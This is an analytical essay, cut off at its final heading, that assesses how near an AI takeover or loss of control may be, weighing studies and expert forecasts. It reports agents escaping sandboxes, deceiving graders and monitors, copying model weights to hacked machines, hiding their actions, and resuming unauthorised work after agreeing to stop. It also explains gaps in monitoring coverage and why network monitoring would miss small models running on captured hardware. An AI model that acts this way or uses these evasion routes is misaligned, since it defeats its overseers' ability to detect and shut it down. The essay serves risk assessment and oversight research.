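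METR discloses the compromises behind the report. The companies couldn't veto publication, but they could redact their own information or leave the exercise without anyone being told, so readers can't know whether another company took part and then left. METR also held back some unflattering claims that it considered neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main assessment.

### Has the picture changed since March?

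In the same report, METR expected the plausible robustness of rogue deployments "to increase substantially in the coming months", and tentatively planned a similar exercise for late 2026. It doesn't appear to have published one by early December, and the narrower studies it has published can't show whether the prediction came true.

The most relevant review took place at OpenAI between 21 July and 11 August. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher, and that the two found several new vulnerabilities in the company's monitoring. OpenAI says it has patched all those affecting its production safeguards, but the evaluators haven't verified this. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary that the company had the right to redact.

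CNA's *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI's internal monitoring system* reports that only about 75% to 94% of the internal agent traffic from OpenAI's stronger models was eligible for monitoring. If the rest is scattered at random, an agent taking hundreds of actions would still very likely have some of them monitored. But if an agent can keep all its work in the unmonitored traffic, its risk of discovery doesn't grow with each action, and an estimate like Rein's would be too optimistic.

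The other study, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the models the company had on 15 July were low. But the review was about AI speeding up research and didn't test whether agents could withstand a shutdown.

### Can a model copy itself?

An agent with its own copy of the model no longer depends on its developer. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) defines self-replication as deploying a complete working replica on other machines without human supervision. The replica includes the weights, the code around the model and the software needed to run it.

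The UK AI Security Institute's RepliBench (2025) divided self-replication into four skills: obtaining resources, getting the model's weights out, setting up the model on new computers, and persisting there. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored above 50% on 15 of RepliBench's 20 groups of tasks. A model passes a task if it succeeds at least once in ten attempts, so a model that succeeds on 7% of attempts has about a 52% chance of passing (1 − 0.93¹⁰ ≈ 0.52).

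RepliBench also tested each skill separately, but a real escape requires all of them in sequence. A model with a 60% chance of passing each of four stages would complete all four only 13% of the time if one failure ended the attempt. The Institute later reported that models' measured ability to self-replicate had risen from 5% in 2023 to 60% in 2025, but that no model had spontaneously attempted it in its evaluations.

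Air and colleagues at Palisade Research tested the whole sequence. They told an agent to break into another computer through a flawed web application, take the login details, and set up a working copy of a model there. Developers of closed models don't release their weights, so the Claude and GPT agents copied Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, whose weights anyone can download. By the definition above, they replicated another model rather than themselves. Qwen3.6-27B, a smaller open model, did copy itself.

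| Model | Released | Runs refused | Working copy, excluding refusals |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 0 of 36 | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 6 of 43 | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 4 of 40 | 81% |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 of 50 | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 | November 2025 | 42 of 127 | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 46 of 82 | 33% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | – | 11 of 59 | 33% |

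The improvement within the Claude family came in the steps after the break-in. Opus 4 gained full control of the target in all 36 of its runs but got a copy working in only two. Opus 4.6 was no better at breaking in, but much better at moving large files and getting unfamiliar software to run. On these easy targets, the gap between having the separate skills and completing an escape narrowed considerably in nine months.

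In another experiment, Qwen3.6-27B started on a machine in Canada and copied itself to the United States, then Finland, then India. Each new copy launched the next attack, and the chain took 2 hours and 41 minutes without human help. This proves that such a chain is possible, but a single demonstration isn't enough to estimate how often such chains would succeed.

Whether copies would multiply depends on how many successors each produces before somebody shuts it down:

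successors per copy = attempts before shutdown × chance of success per attempt

The population grows if each copy leaves more than one successor on average, and dies out if that average stays below one. If each attempt to copy takes an hour and succeeds 6% of the time, a copy that lasts ten hours leaves 0.6 successors on average, so the population shrinks. A copy that lasts ten days, which Air and colleagues cite as the median time companies take to detect an intrusion, leaves about 14. Even an agent that usually fails to copy itself could therefore spread quickly if it kept finding suitable machines.

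Outside the laboratory, the hardest part would probably be finding machines that are both suitable and vulnerable. Air and colleagues also consider this the likely bottleneck, but they didn't test it. They told the agents which computer to attack, and each target had one easy flaw, no defences, and login details stored where real web applications rarely keep them. Each target also needed a powerful graphics processor, the kind of chip that runs AI models, and few computers on the open internet have one.

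### How February's expert judgement has aged

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February, noted that models that behaved dangerously in laboratories typically failed in basic ways or got caught. It argued that a loss of control would require several abilities working together, over long periods and in real conditions, and judged that combination to be "beyond current systems".

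*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (August 2026) also describes current capabilities as insufficient. But it cites the International AI Safety Report for this, so it shouldn't count as a second, more recent assessment.

The part about integration now looks out of date. Palisade's agents combined hacking, copying and installation in one run, and in July hundreds of agents worked together for days against real companies. The October 2026 review by Uuk and colleagues rates autonomous replication "speculative", but that rating covers only models from before the second half of 2025, so it doesn't show that the older judgement still holds. The strongest Claude model of that time scored 6% in Palisade's test.

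The part about robustness has held up better, mainly because nobody has seriously tested it. METR judged in the spring that agents couldn't survive a determined effort to shut them down, but Kinniment and colleagues report that models have become more capable since then, so that judgment may no longer apply.

### A forecast of 100,000 rogue AIs

*AI 2027 - Rogue Replication Timeline* (Ånestrand, May 2025) describes an imagined scenario in which copies spread. It branches off from AI 2027, other forecasters' detailed story about very rapid AI progress. In this version, the first AI able to replicate without human control appears in early 2026. About six months later, a sufficiently capable model becomes freely available. Some people run it carelessly, while others give it money and instructions to copy itself. About 100,000 rogue copies are running by November 2026, and about a million by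 early 2027.

"Rogue" is used broadly here. Most of these AIs operate beyond anyone's control but never turned against anyone. Seventy percent are trying to earn money, many for the people who launched them, and another 20% are engaged in cyberwarfare with government backing.

The scenario got the ability roughly right. By May 2026, freely available models could hack a computer and copy themselves to it, at least under Palisade's easy conditions. The population of rogue AIs it predicted hasn't visibly appeared. In the scenario, governments set up teams to hunt rogue AIs within months, but the public debate in 2026 was still about whether any existed. Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's chief futurist, wrote only that he "wouldn't be terribly surprised" if the number were above zero, in a post quoted by ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Rogue AI Agents wreak havoc as concern grows at OpenAI*. The July agents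 don't fit the forecast, because they were running in a company's test and weren't spreading copies of their model.

Money may be one reason for the difference. Air and colleagues estimate that renting a chip that can run Qwen3.6-27B costs $1 to $2 an hour. If each of 100,000 copies had its own chip, the rent would come to $2.4 million to $4.8 million a day. In a test that 80,000 Hours describes, Claude Opus 4.7 had $5,000, internet access and four days to make as much money as possible. It made no money in any of four runs.

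A small group of agents could keep itself running more easily. The same $5,000 would run one copy of Qwen3.6-27B for three to seven months without any income. Stealing computing power would cost even less, but its owner might notice.

### Could anyone unplug an escaped agent?

Aguirre's example of an agent that rents outside computers is at the upper edge of bounded loss of control. He thinks such an agent would be very hard to stop. "They can't unplug you," he says in Gulf News' *Experts warn rogue-like AI bots could target critical global infrastructure* (2026), because either the agent is paying for the computers itself or the people paying don't know it's there. It could then spread by hacking more hardware or getting money such as Bitcoin.

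Aguirre has shown only that the developer can't unplug the agent. The owner of the hardware still can, but has to know there is a reason to. In Harvard Magazine's *Treat AI Like a New Species, Harvard Scientist Says*, Joshua Joseph, chief AI scientist at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, lists what a shutdown would require. Someone has to trace the harm to a rogue agent, find the hardware and whoever is responsible for it, and have some way of forcing them to switch it off. The last step could fail if the agent is running in another country.

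Copying makes agents harder to shut down. Suppose investigators find and remove 990 of 1,000 copies. If the remaining ten double every day, there will be more than 1,000 again within a week. A shutdown has to remove nearly every copy, or keep removing copies faster than they spread.

Achiam is calmer about the outcome, though he expects many rogue AIs within a few years and calls relying purely on containment or alignment wishful thinking. He thinks any rogue AIs that exist now are probably not very good at what they do and won't last long without substantial human help. He considers loss of control "a matter of degree" and asks what coercive power rogue AIs would have.

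The blog that quotes him answers that agents could take over the software behind banks, power grids and air traffic control. That would let them do a great deal of damage, but it wouldn't necessarily let them make people obey. Ransomware gangs suggest a middle position, since they can force a hospital to pay by locking its files but can't run a country. An agent with similar skills would have at least that much coercive power for as long as it stayed online.

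Aguirre and Achiam are also talking about different things. *The Loss of Control Playbook* measures an event by its severity (how many people it affects and how badly) and its persistence (how hard the harm is to interrupt). Aguirre's argument is about persistence, while Achiam's question about coercive power is about severity. An agent could keep running for years on a few rented machines without achieving much, or it could cause a disaster and stop running the same day.

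For now, the agents that could most easily run unnoticed on a single rented chip are probably not the ones that could do the most harm. Thickstun pointed out that few computers could host the smartest models, and told Gulf News that fears of a takeover would feel more realistic with theoretical evidence that such a model could replicate itself on other systems. Palisade had already published practical evidence of this for smaller models, which don't need a data centre. Achiam's calm is therefore most justified while small models remain much weaker than the best ones, but on Palisade's test, at least, the small model Qwen3.6-27B had already caught up with GPT-5.4.

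## How strong is the argument for a takeover within six to twelve months?

In the spring, METR judged that agents couldn't survive a determined effort by one company to shut them down. In a takeover, they would have to survive such efforts by every government. Christiano thinks AI capable of that could exist within a year, because AI is starting to do the research that improves AI. The internet scenario that Amodei warns about would require much less capable AI.

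### Christiano's argument

Christiano (2026), in *personal statement on joining the openai board*, gave a compact version of his argument in September. With the later steps from his lectures and interviews, it has six premises:

1. AI does more and more of the research that improves AI, and progress speeds up.
2. Within about a year, this produces superintelligence, meaning AI much better than humans at almost everything.
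3. These systems still pursue high scores, because that is what training rewarded.
4. They come to treat humans as an obstacle.
5. The people overseeing them notice too late, or can't act on what they notice.
6. The systems win the resulting conflict.

The first premise requires each new AI to speed up research by more than the work grows from one round to the next. Each improvement is usually harder to find than the last, and experiments still need computing power. Suppose the first round takes six months, and each later round needs 1.5 times as much work as the one before. If each new AI works three times as fast as the last, the rounds take six months, three months, six weeks and so on, and they all fit within one year unless another limit slows them down. If each new AI works only 1.2 times as fast, the second round takes seven and a half months and the third more than nine.

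Christiano calls the evidence on this "very uncertain". But he thinks the feedback might be strong enough that the six months after AI fully automates the research could bring more algorithmic progress than the nearly ten years since the Transformer, the design behind today's language models.

His timetable leaves little room for a takeover within a year. In September he cited OpenAI's prediction that AI might be able to do all AI research within 18 months. His own forecast ranged from several months to several years. If AI fully automated the research at the end of OpenAI's period, in March 2028, and superintelligence followed six months later, a takeover could happen within his three-year window but not his one-year window. For a takeover by November 2027, AI would have to fully automate the research by about May 2027, or the later steps would have to go faster than he describes.

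### Amodei's narrower argument

Amodei's scenario doesn't require AI to automate research or surpass humans at everything. It can be set out in five premises, the first two of which are his own stated conditions:

1. Within six to twelve months, agents become considerably more capable than those of July.
2. They are about as misaligned as the July agents were.
3. A large group of them gets out of its developer's systems.
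4. The group has some reason to take over machines on a huge scale.
5. Defenders can't clear those machines quickly.

Agents escaped from OpenAI's sandbox in May and again in July, so the third premise has good support. The fourth is the weakest, because agents that broke into Hugging Face to learn about a scorer would have no obvious use for millions of home computers. They might use them if they needed computing power or somewhere to hide, and METR found that computing power was the most likely reason for a rogue deployment.

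Thickstun objects that few computers could host the models. This is less of a problem for this scenario than for an agent copying itself, because infected computers in a botnet only follow commands and don't need to run the model. The agents giving the commands still need computers that can host it. If they run in their developer's data centre, the developer can stop them, although the malware would remain on the infected machines.

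Seizing the *whole* internet would also be very hard, because its machines run different software and defenders have AI too. But a swarm that seized only a small part of it might do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. Amodei's scenario, at least if it includes partial versions, therefore seems considerably more likely than Christiano's.

### What the stated figures imply

Christiano has given several probabilities in the past few months, not all for the same event. The September figures below come from his statement, and the November figures come from his interview with Patel and his first lecture, as published by Christiano and Wiblin.

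| Date in 2026 | Event | Probability | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| September | Catastrophic and irreversible loss of control within a year | 4% | All things considered |
| September | The same within three years | 15% | All things considered |
| November | Takeover within a year | Nearer 10% than 1% | None stated |
| November | Takeover within a year | Significantly more than 10% | Developers go at full speed, without precautions that would slow them much |
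| November | Superintelligence within a year | About 1 in 3 | The current trajectory, with no slowdown |
| November | Takeover, apparently within three years | About 1 in 2 | Developers build AI in the fastest and easiest way |

The last row needs some interpretation because Christiano compared the risk to a coin flip while explaining his sentence about the next three years, but didn't repeat the deadline.

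His one-year figure seems to have more than doubled in two months, but the newer figure is imprecise. He called it "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk", which Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, rounds to 10%. By ratio, 4% is already nearer to 10% than to 1%, so he could have said the same thing in September. He probably has become more worried, because he said in his second lecture that his estimate for sustained acceleration had risen from 50% to about two thirds. According to Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026), he added that the data behind this deserved little confidence.

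Dividing the 10% chance of a takeover by the one-in-three chance of superintelligence gives

0.10 ÷ 0.33 ≈ 0.30

So if superintelligence arrived within the year, the chance of a takeover would be about 30%. This assumes that a takeover requires superintelligence and that both figures depend on the same conditions. They probably don't, because the one-in-three figure applies only if nobody slows down, while the 10% figure seems to allow for some slowing.

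If there is an even chance that developers slow down enough to prevent it this year, the probability of superintelligence falls from a third to a sixth. The 10% estimate would then imply a 60% chance of takeover if superintelligence arrives. That is closer to Christiano's statement in September that he would expect humans to lose control permanently if companies built superintelligence without more robust alignment. But if two of the ten percentage points come from takeovers by less capable AI, the original calculation gives 24% instead of 30%.

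### Which premises carry the result

The 10% can also be written as a product of six probabilities, each of which assumes that the earlier premises hold. Take two thirds for acceleration, one half for superintelligence arriving within the year, and 74% for each of the other four:

0.67 × 0.5 × 0.74 × 0.74 × 0.74 × 0.74 ≈ 0.10

Only the two-thirds figure comes from Christiano, and he didn't attach it to a particular year. The other values are illustrative, as are the low and high values in the next table, where each row changes only one premise.

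| Premise | Starting value | Low value → takeover | High value → takeover |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1. Research speeds itself up | 67% | 33% → 5% | 90% → 13% |
| 2. Superintelligence within the year | 50% | 2% → 0.4% | 80% → 16% |
| 3. It seeks scores | 74% | 40% → 5% | 95% → 13% |
| 4. It treats humans as an obstacle | 74% | 10% → 1% | 95% → 13% |
| 5. Oversight fails | 74% | 30% → 4% | 95% → 13% |
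| 6. It wins | 74% | 30% → 4% | 95% → 13% |

Halving the probability of any premise halves the result, so it matters how far a reasonable person could move each estimate. Reasonable estimates vary most for the second premise, because even Christiano thinks full automation of AI research, which would come first, could take several years. The estimate for the fourth could also be much lower, since nobody has seen agents treat humans in general as an obstacle, but score-seeking is harder to doubt after July.

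The premises also affect one another. If superintelligence would nearly always fool its overseers and win, the last two values should be about 95% each. To keep the 30%, the chance that the systems had the motive to take over would then have to be only one in three. So the date depends mainly on the second premise, and what happens after it depends mainly on the third and fourth.

Multiplying the probabilities of many steps can make a conclusion look less likely than it is, because people hesitate to call any step nearly certain. An event can also happen by a route that isn't on the list. The table is more useful for finding disagreements than for estimating the risk.

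### Will superintelligence arrive within a year?

Thickstun thinks the idea of AI improving rapidly until humans can't control it is far removed from current events. "This does not seem to be a scenario that has come to pass," he told Anadolu. That is true, but Christiano's forecast is about the next year.

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus has long argued that language models are unreliable on problems unlike those in their training data. In September he disputed that GPT-6 Astra was artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI roughly as capable as a person at all kinds of tasks. Even if he is right about that, the first premise could still hold, because it only requires AI that is good at AI research.

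Patel (2026) makes this reply at length in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*. He concedes that current AI is worse than humans at almost everything, but says that GPT-6, though its skills are still narrow, does basically everything much better than GPT-3. He imagines AI researchers making that much progress in one year, which would produce a more general system even if the researchers were specialists.

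Cindy Wu, one of the people Patel answers, thinks he skips the hard part of defining a score that captures real progress and resists gaming, which somebody must do before AI can improve it. Patel replies that AI research has many such measures, including how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen and how fast it masters an unfamiliar video game. He also cites a study he funded, which found that better data explained more of the progress in pre-training (the stage when models learn to predict text) than better model designs did. The data improved mainly through better filtering and better synthetic text, both of which machine-learning researchers can produce without expertise in other fields.

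His reply is convincing on pre-training but weaker on the skills a takeover would require, such as political judgement, which are harder to score. Wu's objection complicates the case for both sides, because if AI researchers game their own measures, progress will be slower than it looks, but the resulting models will have had more practice at gaming. Patel believes in the feedback loop but expects superintelligence by 2030 rather than by next November.

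Christiano's evidence for a faster timetable comes mainly from the past few months. In his second lecture, he cited a test of freelance jobs that take about 10 hours. AI systems did less than 2% of them acceptably a year ago and do about 40% now, according to Infobae. He also said AI had advanced more in mathematics in October than in the previous decade, and asked what would happen if machine learning followed. According to BetaKit, he cautioned that machine learning is "messier" and more limited by computing power, though it also attracts more money and attention. The computing limit matters because a model can often check a proof with little computing power, while testing whether a new training method works at scale may require an expensive training run.

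Christiano has underestimated AI progress before. In a 2023 interview with Patel, he gave a 15% chance of AI far beyond human ability by 2030 and a 40% chance by 2040. This November, in an interview quoted by thezvi, he said the most obvious way he had been wrong was that "things have moved way faster than I anticipated". His error is a good reason to distrust forecasts of slow progress.

It is a weaker reason to expect a takeover, because forecasters have been worse at predicting how AI would use its abilities than at predicting the abilities themselves. The rogue-replication scenario, for example, was roughly right about self-copying models, but the large rogue population it predicted hasn't visibly appeared. Adjusting for Christiano's past errors would raise the probabilities of the first two premises but not the other four.

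### Would it turn on people, and would it win?

thezvi, who finds Christiano persuasive, suspects that many people don't believe an incident like July's could snowball until humanity struggled to recover. This is the fourth premise, and it is where the argument goes furthest beyond the evidence. An agent that wants a high score on one task may need to control the grader for only an hour. To want permanent control of the world, it would need an aim that outlasts the task, or a reason to think people would take its reward away later.

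Some evidence suggests that agents are moving in that direction. In tests that the UK AI Security Institute disclosed in August, Claude Mythos created fake accounts imitating real people to get into a service for attempted cyberattacks, then tried to hide what it had done. It deceived people, whereas the July agents had mostly deceived automated graders. Bruce Schneier, a security expert at the Harvard Kennedy School, still doesn't see malice in such cases. He compares agents to a genie that grants a wish in a way its owner didn't want. An agent like that could do enormous damage, but it might still stop when told to.

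Christiano expects oversight to get harder because people will soon struggle to follow large parts of AI development and will need AI to check AI. US Senator Blumenthal raised a more immediate concern in a September letter to Altman (Office of Senator Blumenthal, 2026). He cited reports that OpenAI had restricted independent auditing and that GPT-6 Astra was even less auditable than earlier models. These are allegations, but OpenAI's staff did miss the July attack while it was happening.

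However, weaker systems should show warning signs before superintelligent ones arrive. The events of July were such a warning, and companies responded with pauses and better monitoring. The premise therefore depends on how much time passes between a clear warning and the first system that humans can't stop, and that may be very little in a six-month intelligence explosion.

On the last premise, Christiano lists hacking, persuasion, robots, drones and new weapons among the ways AI could overpower people. He also argues that people would have to agree to shut AI down, that AI could disrupt that agreement, and that countries would fear falling behind rivals who kept theirs running. He describes billions of AI systems that outperform the best humans at everything, but BetaKit gives this as a projection for four years from now, so it doesn't support a takeover next year. Within twelve months,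 AI would have few robots to command and would have to win mainly through computers and the people it could deceive or pay.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists who write about AI as a "normal technology", think powerful methods take decades to change the world because organisations adopt them slowly. If they are right, even a brilliant AI would control little outside its data centre. But AI companies have adopted agents very quickly, and a hacker can attack a hospital whether or not it has adopted AI. Slow adoption is therefore a strong argument against rapid economic change but a weaker one against sabotage. It does count against a full takeover, because ruling a country takes much more than breaking into its computers.

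### What an expert's number is worth

Narayanan and Kapoor (2026), in *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*, object to the probability estimates themselves. Insurers can estimate the risk of a car accident from thousands of similar drivers, and astronomers can estimate the risk of an asteroid impact partly from physics. Forecasters of an AI catastrophe have only their own judgement, because they lack both a set of similar past events and a reliable theory. Narayanan and Kapoor worry that policymakers will treat this judgement like the output of a tested model.

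Christiano says much the same about his own figures. The objection shows that the 10% has no special authority, but not that it is too high, because a forecast of 0.1% has no reference class either. Narayanan and Kapoor also object only to using such forecasts in public policy, not to producing them as research, and Narayanan advises the Forecasting Research Institute on its panel of AI experts.

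Waiting a year without seeing a takeover would do little to show which forecasters are right. Suppose you trust two forecasters equally, and one puts the risk of a takeover next year at 10% and the other at 0.1%. If no takeover happens, you should still give the first about 47% of your trust and the second 53%. Forecasters' predictions about intermediate steps, such as how soon AI will do most of a laboratory's research, are much easier to check.

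Averaging the experts' estimates doesn't solve the problem. Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* discusses a December 2024 survey in which researchers estimated the chance of extinction or extreme disempowerment. The median was 10%, but a quarter of the researchers said 1% or less and a quarter said 25% or more. Hanania concludes that the field can't agree on anything.

Survey estimates also cover different events. According to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*, a panel of 272 experts judged 18 of 24 AI risks more than 10% likely to cause a catastrophe by 2030. But their definition of catastrophe included losses of more than $100 billion, so Amodei's botnet would qualify without anything like a takeover. The same article cites an older tournament's estimate of about a 3% risk of human extinction from AI this century, or roughly 0.04% a year if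 spread evenly. That is about 1/250 of Christiano's 10%. The estimates differ partly because people could survive a takeover.

Policymakers may not need a precise figure. One reader of Hanania's article argues that a 2% and a 17% chance of extinction call for much the same response: cutting the risk by a few orders of magnitude. That seems right for cheap precautions such as better monitoring. It is less convincing for a long halt to AI development, which might be justified at 17% but not at 0.02%.

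### Who benefits from the estimates

Thickstun calls the companies' accounts of their own incidents a "sales pitch". He told Anadolu that OpenAI has always had an interest in exaggerating what its systems can do, because this attracts investment and could lead to regulation that puts the big companies at the centre. Schneier disagrees. He said that after some people called the Hugging Face attack a marketing gimmick, similar behaviour appeared elsewhere, including in tests by the UK AI Security Institute, which does not sell AI models.

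Anthropic warns in the prospectus for its planned stock-market listing that AI could pose an "existential threat to humanity", according to the Harvard Gazette's *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?* (2026). The warning isn't an obvious sales pitch, but it is weak evidence of what the company expects, since companies routinely list remote risks to protect themselves from lawsuits.

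Christiano says he holds no OpenAI equity. He runs a research organisation, and Infobae reports Gizmodo's point that some AI safety groups raise money and benefit from urgency, although Gizmodo thought it cynical to consider only that motive. His seat on the board could instead give him a reason to understate the risk. Some commenters on his September statement argued that he had softened it because he was now a director.

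Sceptics have interests too. Companies that sell AI would lose money in a slowdown, and academics who have spent years calling AI overhyped have reputations to protect. Examining Christiano's or Thickstun's motives can't settle whether research will speed itself up. Evidence that outsiders can examine is more useful, so the redactions in METR's study of Anthropic matter a lot.

### How pauses and safeguards change the forecast

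Christiano's higher figures are for a scenario in which developers don't slow down, but in September OpenAI announced a pause in training its most advanced models. For example, if the risk over a year is 20% at full speed and 2% if companies slow down substantially, an even chance of slowing down makes the overall risk 11%. If a credible agreement raises that chance to 90%, the risk falls to 3.8%, even though nobody's view of the technology has changed. A year without a takeover wouldn't then show that 11% had been too high.

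The same reasoning makes low forecasts hard to interpret. Another of Hanania's readers suggests that some optimists may be assuming governments will step in. If so, using their forecasts to argue that governments needn't act would be circular.

A six-month pause in training may also only postpone the danger by about six months, unless people use the time to make the next models safer. Christiano is particularly worried that if a company builds a dangerous model and then stops, someone could steal the model or the methods behind it and carry on. He told Patel that "extremely unsophisticated actors" had recently got into systems at both OpenAI and Anthropic, and Constantin reports that they had enough access to extract most of the work on algorithms.

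He therefore wants companies to stop improving their training algorithms now, until their security is better. He thinks the security work would take at least several months, possibly six to twelve, which is about as long as his shorter window for a takeover. A company that waited for clear danger before starting might finish too late. He admits that few people share his view. In July, 1,378 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter saying that each company is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone, so a pause by one of them may not last.

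New safeguards probably lower the risk more in Amodei's scenario than in Christiano's. OpenAI can test a monitor or a stronger sandbox on agents only slightly weaker than the ones Amodei worries about. But nobody can test these safeguards on a superintelligence before one exists, and in a rapid intelligence explosion, tests on weaker models might be out of date within weeks.

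## What evidence would move the estimated date?

An observation should change a forecast only if it is more likely when the forecast is right than when it is wrong. Many alarming stories about AI agents don't meet this standard. For example, if agents broke out of another hacking test in January, Christiano and most of his critics could both say they had expected it, because agents that pursue high scores would do that whether or not a takeover is coming.

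Bayes' rule gives the size of the change:

new probability = P × A / (P × A + (1 − P) × B)

P is the probability you gave the hypothesis before seeing the finding. A is the chance of seeing the finding if the hypothesis is true, and B is the chance if it is false.

Suppose you think there is a 10% chance that agents will cause a serious loss of control within a year. You then learn that a new model deceived its monitors during ordinary work for customers. If you think the chance of such a finding was 80% if a serious loss of control is coming and 30% if it isn't, your estimate should rise to 0.08 / (0.08 + 0.27), or about 23%. If you replace the 30% with 70%, your estimate should rise only to about 11%.

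Reassuring results often move the estimate less than alarming ones. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a new model is deceptive, and its developer tests it for deception. A safe model would pass 95% of the time and a deceptive one 80%, because a deceptive model usually recognises the test or behaves well while people are watching. A pass lowers the probability of deception only to about 8.6% (0.08 / (0.08 + 0.855)), while a failure raises it to about 31%. The larger effect of a failure doesn't bias the estimate upwards, because passes are much more common and the two results average out to the original 10%.

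Five passes in a row would lower the estimate to about 4.5% if the tests were independent. But if the model passes each time for the same reason, the later passes add almost nothing. OpenAI argued on 3 December that fixed tests, monitoring of real use and adversarial audits are more convincing together than any one alone. That seems right, mainly because different methods are less likely to fail for the same reason. Likewise, two independent findings like the one about the deceived monitors would raise the estimate from 10% to 44%, but ten articles about one such finding should leave it at 23%.

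A yearly probability also has to be converted into a date. If the risk stayed at 10% a year, the chance that the event had happened would reach one half after about six and a half years. At 23% a year, that would take less than three years. The real risk won't stay constant while agents improve, and some evidence affects whether the event happens more than when. Proof that training never gives models the goal of lasting control would lower the risk in every year, while evidence that AI research had stopped speeding up would mostly delay the event.

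### Seven indicators

The table lists seven things that could change the estimates, with their state in early December 2026.

| Indicator | Present state | Would bring the date nearer | Would push the date back | Who could publish it | Degree of loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incidents per agent-day | Many counts, but no developer's full rate | Newer models have a higher rate on the same work | The rate falls sharply while monitoring stays as good | Developers, assessors with access to logs | Deviation, bounded |
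| Time from breach to detection | 54 days after the first escape in May; 15 minutes in a September case | Investigators keep finding breaches that are weeks old | Staff find nearly all planted breaches within minutes | Developers, victims, outside testers | Bounded |
| Sustained operation without human support | No confirmed case; small models can copy themselves to easy targets | An agent keeps itself running for weeks or returns after a shutdown | Capable agents keep failing in realistic trials | Cloud companies, police, government testers | Bounded, strict |
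| The same hidden aim in different contexts | No clear case outside experiments that planted the aim | Copies of a model hide and pursue one unassigned aim in unrelated jobs | Thorough searches find only aims that change with the task | Developers, Apollo Research, Goodfire | Strict |
| Resistance aimed at overseers | Agents have suppressed alerts and resumed work after agreeing to stop | Agents obstruct staff to avoid shutdown when no task depends on it | Groups of agents stop reliably in surprise drills | Developers, large customers | Bounded, strict |
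| Sustained research speed-up | METR estimates 1.3 to 3 times at Anthropic | The speed-up grows, or appears at other companies too | Progress returns to its earlier pace | Developers, METR | Mainly strict |
| Written reasoning that reveals intentions | Still informative, but some newer models evade monitors better | Models carry out complex hidden plans that their reasoning doesn't reveal | Monitors keep finding planted plots as models improve | Developers, Apollo Research, METR | All three |

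The UK AI Security Institute has published a rate like the one the first row needs, but per run instead of per agent-day. In its August evaluation, agents took unsanctioned actions on the live internet in 10 of 122 runs (8%), according to Eurasia Review's *How We Will Know We Have Lost Control Of AI*. The testers had deliberately enabled internet access, and the developers' safeguards against hacking were off, so this rate doesn't apply to ordinary use. The sample is also small enough that the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 4% to 15%. If the next model did the same in 5 of 122 runs, the difference could easily be chance.

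More disclosure will make raw incident counts harder to interpret. The Indian Express' *How ‘rogue’ AI agents became a ‘warning shot’ about humans losing control* reports that OpenAI announced a new system for disclosing incidents in September.

Detection times look better than they are, because a company can time only the breaches it finds. If ten breaches occur in January and staff find six within an hour, two after two months and two never, a report published on 1 February would give an average of under an hour. Testers can avoid this problem by planting breaches, since they know when each one started and can count those that staff missed. When METR and Redwood tested OpenAI's monitoring in the summer, they found an exploit that could have hidden hundreds of an agent's actions, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times (2026). A second test of the same size that found nothing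 comparable would be better evidence of improvement than a series of fast detections.

Outsiders might notice an agent that keeps itself running. Bollinger and colleagues list 12 traces it could leave. Their interviewees had the most confidence in monitoring network traffic to the few cloud companies that run the most capable models, because an agent that needs one of those models has to contact it for every step of reasoning. But the copies in Palisade's experiment ran on the machines they had captured, so they wouldn't have needed such traffic. A lack of suspicious traffic would be evidence against escaped agents that depend on the strongest models, but not against small models running on captured machines.

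Resistance to overseers is easy to misread. Hindustan Times' *AI security needs to get much more robust*, an editorial on OpenAI's September disclosures, describes an agent that assured a researcher it would stop its unauthorised activity and then resumed it. The agent may have been deceiving the researcher, but it may also have wanted to finish its task or lost the instruction from its context. Those last two explanations would be much less plausible if an agent obstructed its overseers after finishing its task, or kept doing so in unrelated jobs.

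Operators don't need to know why an agent resists to test whether they can stop it. Homeland Security News Wire's *AI Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* proposes a stand-down drill, in which an organisation orders agents to stop and then checks that they have lost access and ceased all activity. The drill should test agents together, because one may keep working after another has acknowledged the order. The Eurasia Review article describes a hypothetical military supply system whose main screen confirms a stop order while a second agent keeps redirecting shipments through another service. A failure like that would raise the risk of a bounded loss of control even if no agent had meant to disobey.

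The most direct evidence about a treacherous turn would be a hidden aim that recurs in different settings. An agent playing a role should change its aims when the role changes, while a model with a lasting aim of its own should pursue it in a programming job, a policy memo and a conversation about its successor. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) summarises earlier joint work with OpenAI showing that models can increasingly favour a grader's preferences over users' instructions as reinforcement learning continues. In some cases the models also favoured the grader's preferences over the stated preferences of OpenAI's leaders. Wanting to please whoever is grading could be a recurring aim, but it falls well short of a plan to take control.

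Repeated cases alone don't establish a strategy either, because copies of a model share its quirks. OpenAI's nine similar cases from October, including the agent that wrote scripts to copy email, may all be side effects of the same training, which would make them closer to one piece of evidence than to nine. Evidence of a strategy would be much stronger if copies working on different tasks each concealed the same aim in a way suited to their task.

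A better measurement of the research speed-up would probably move Christiano's dates more than another incident would. A year brings about 16 months of progress at 1.3 times the old pace and 36 months at three times. METR's current range includes both speeds.

### Can people still read a model's intentions?

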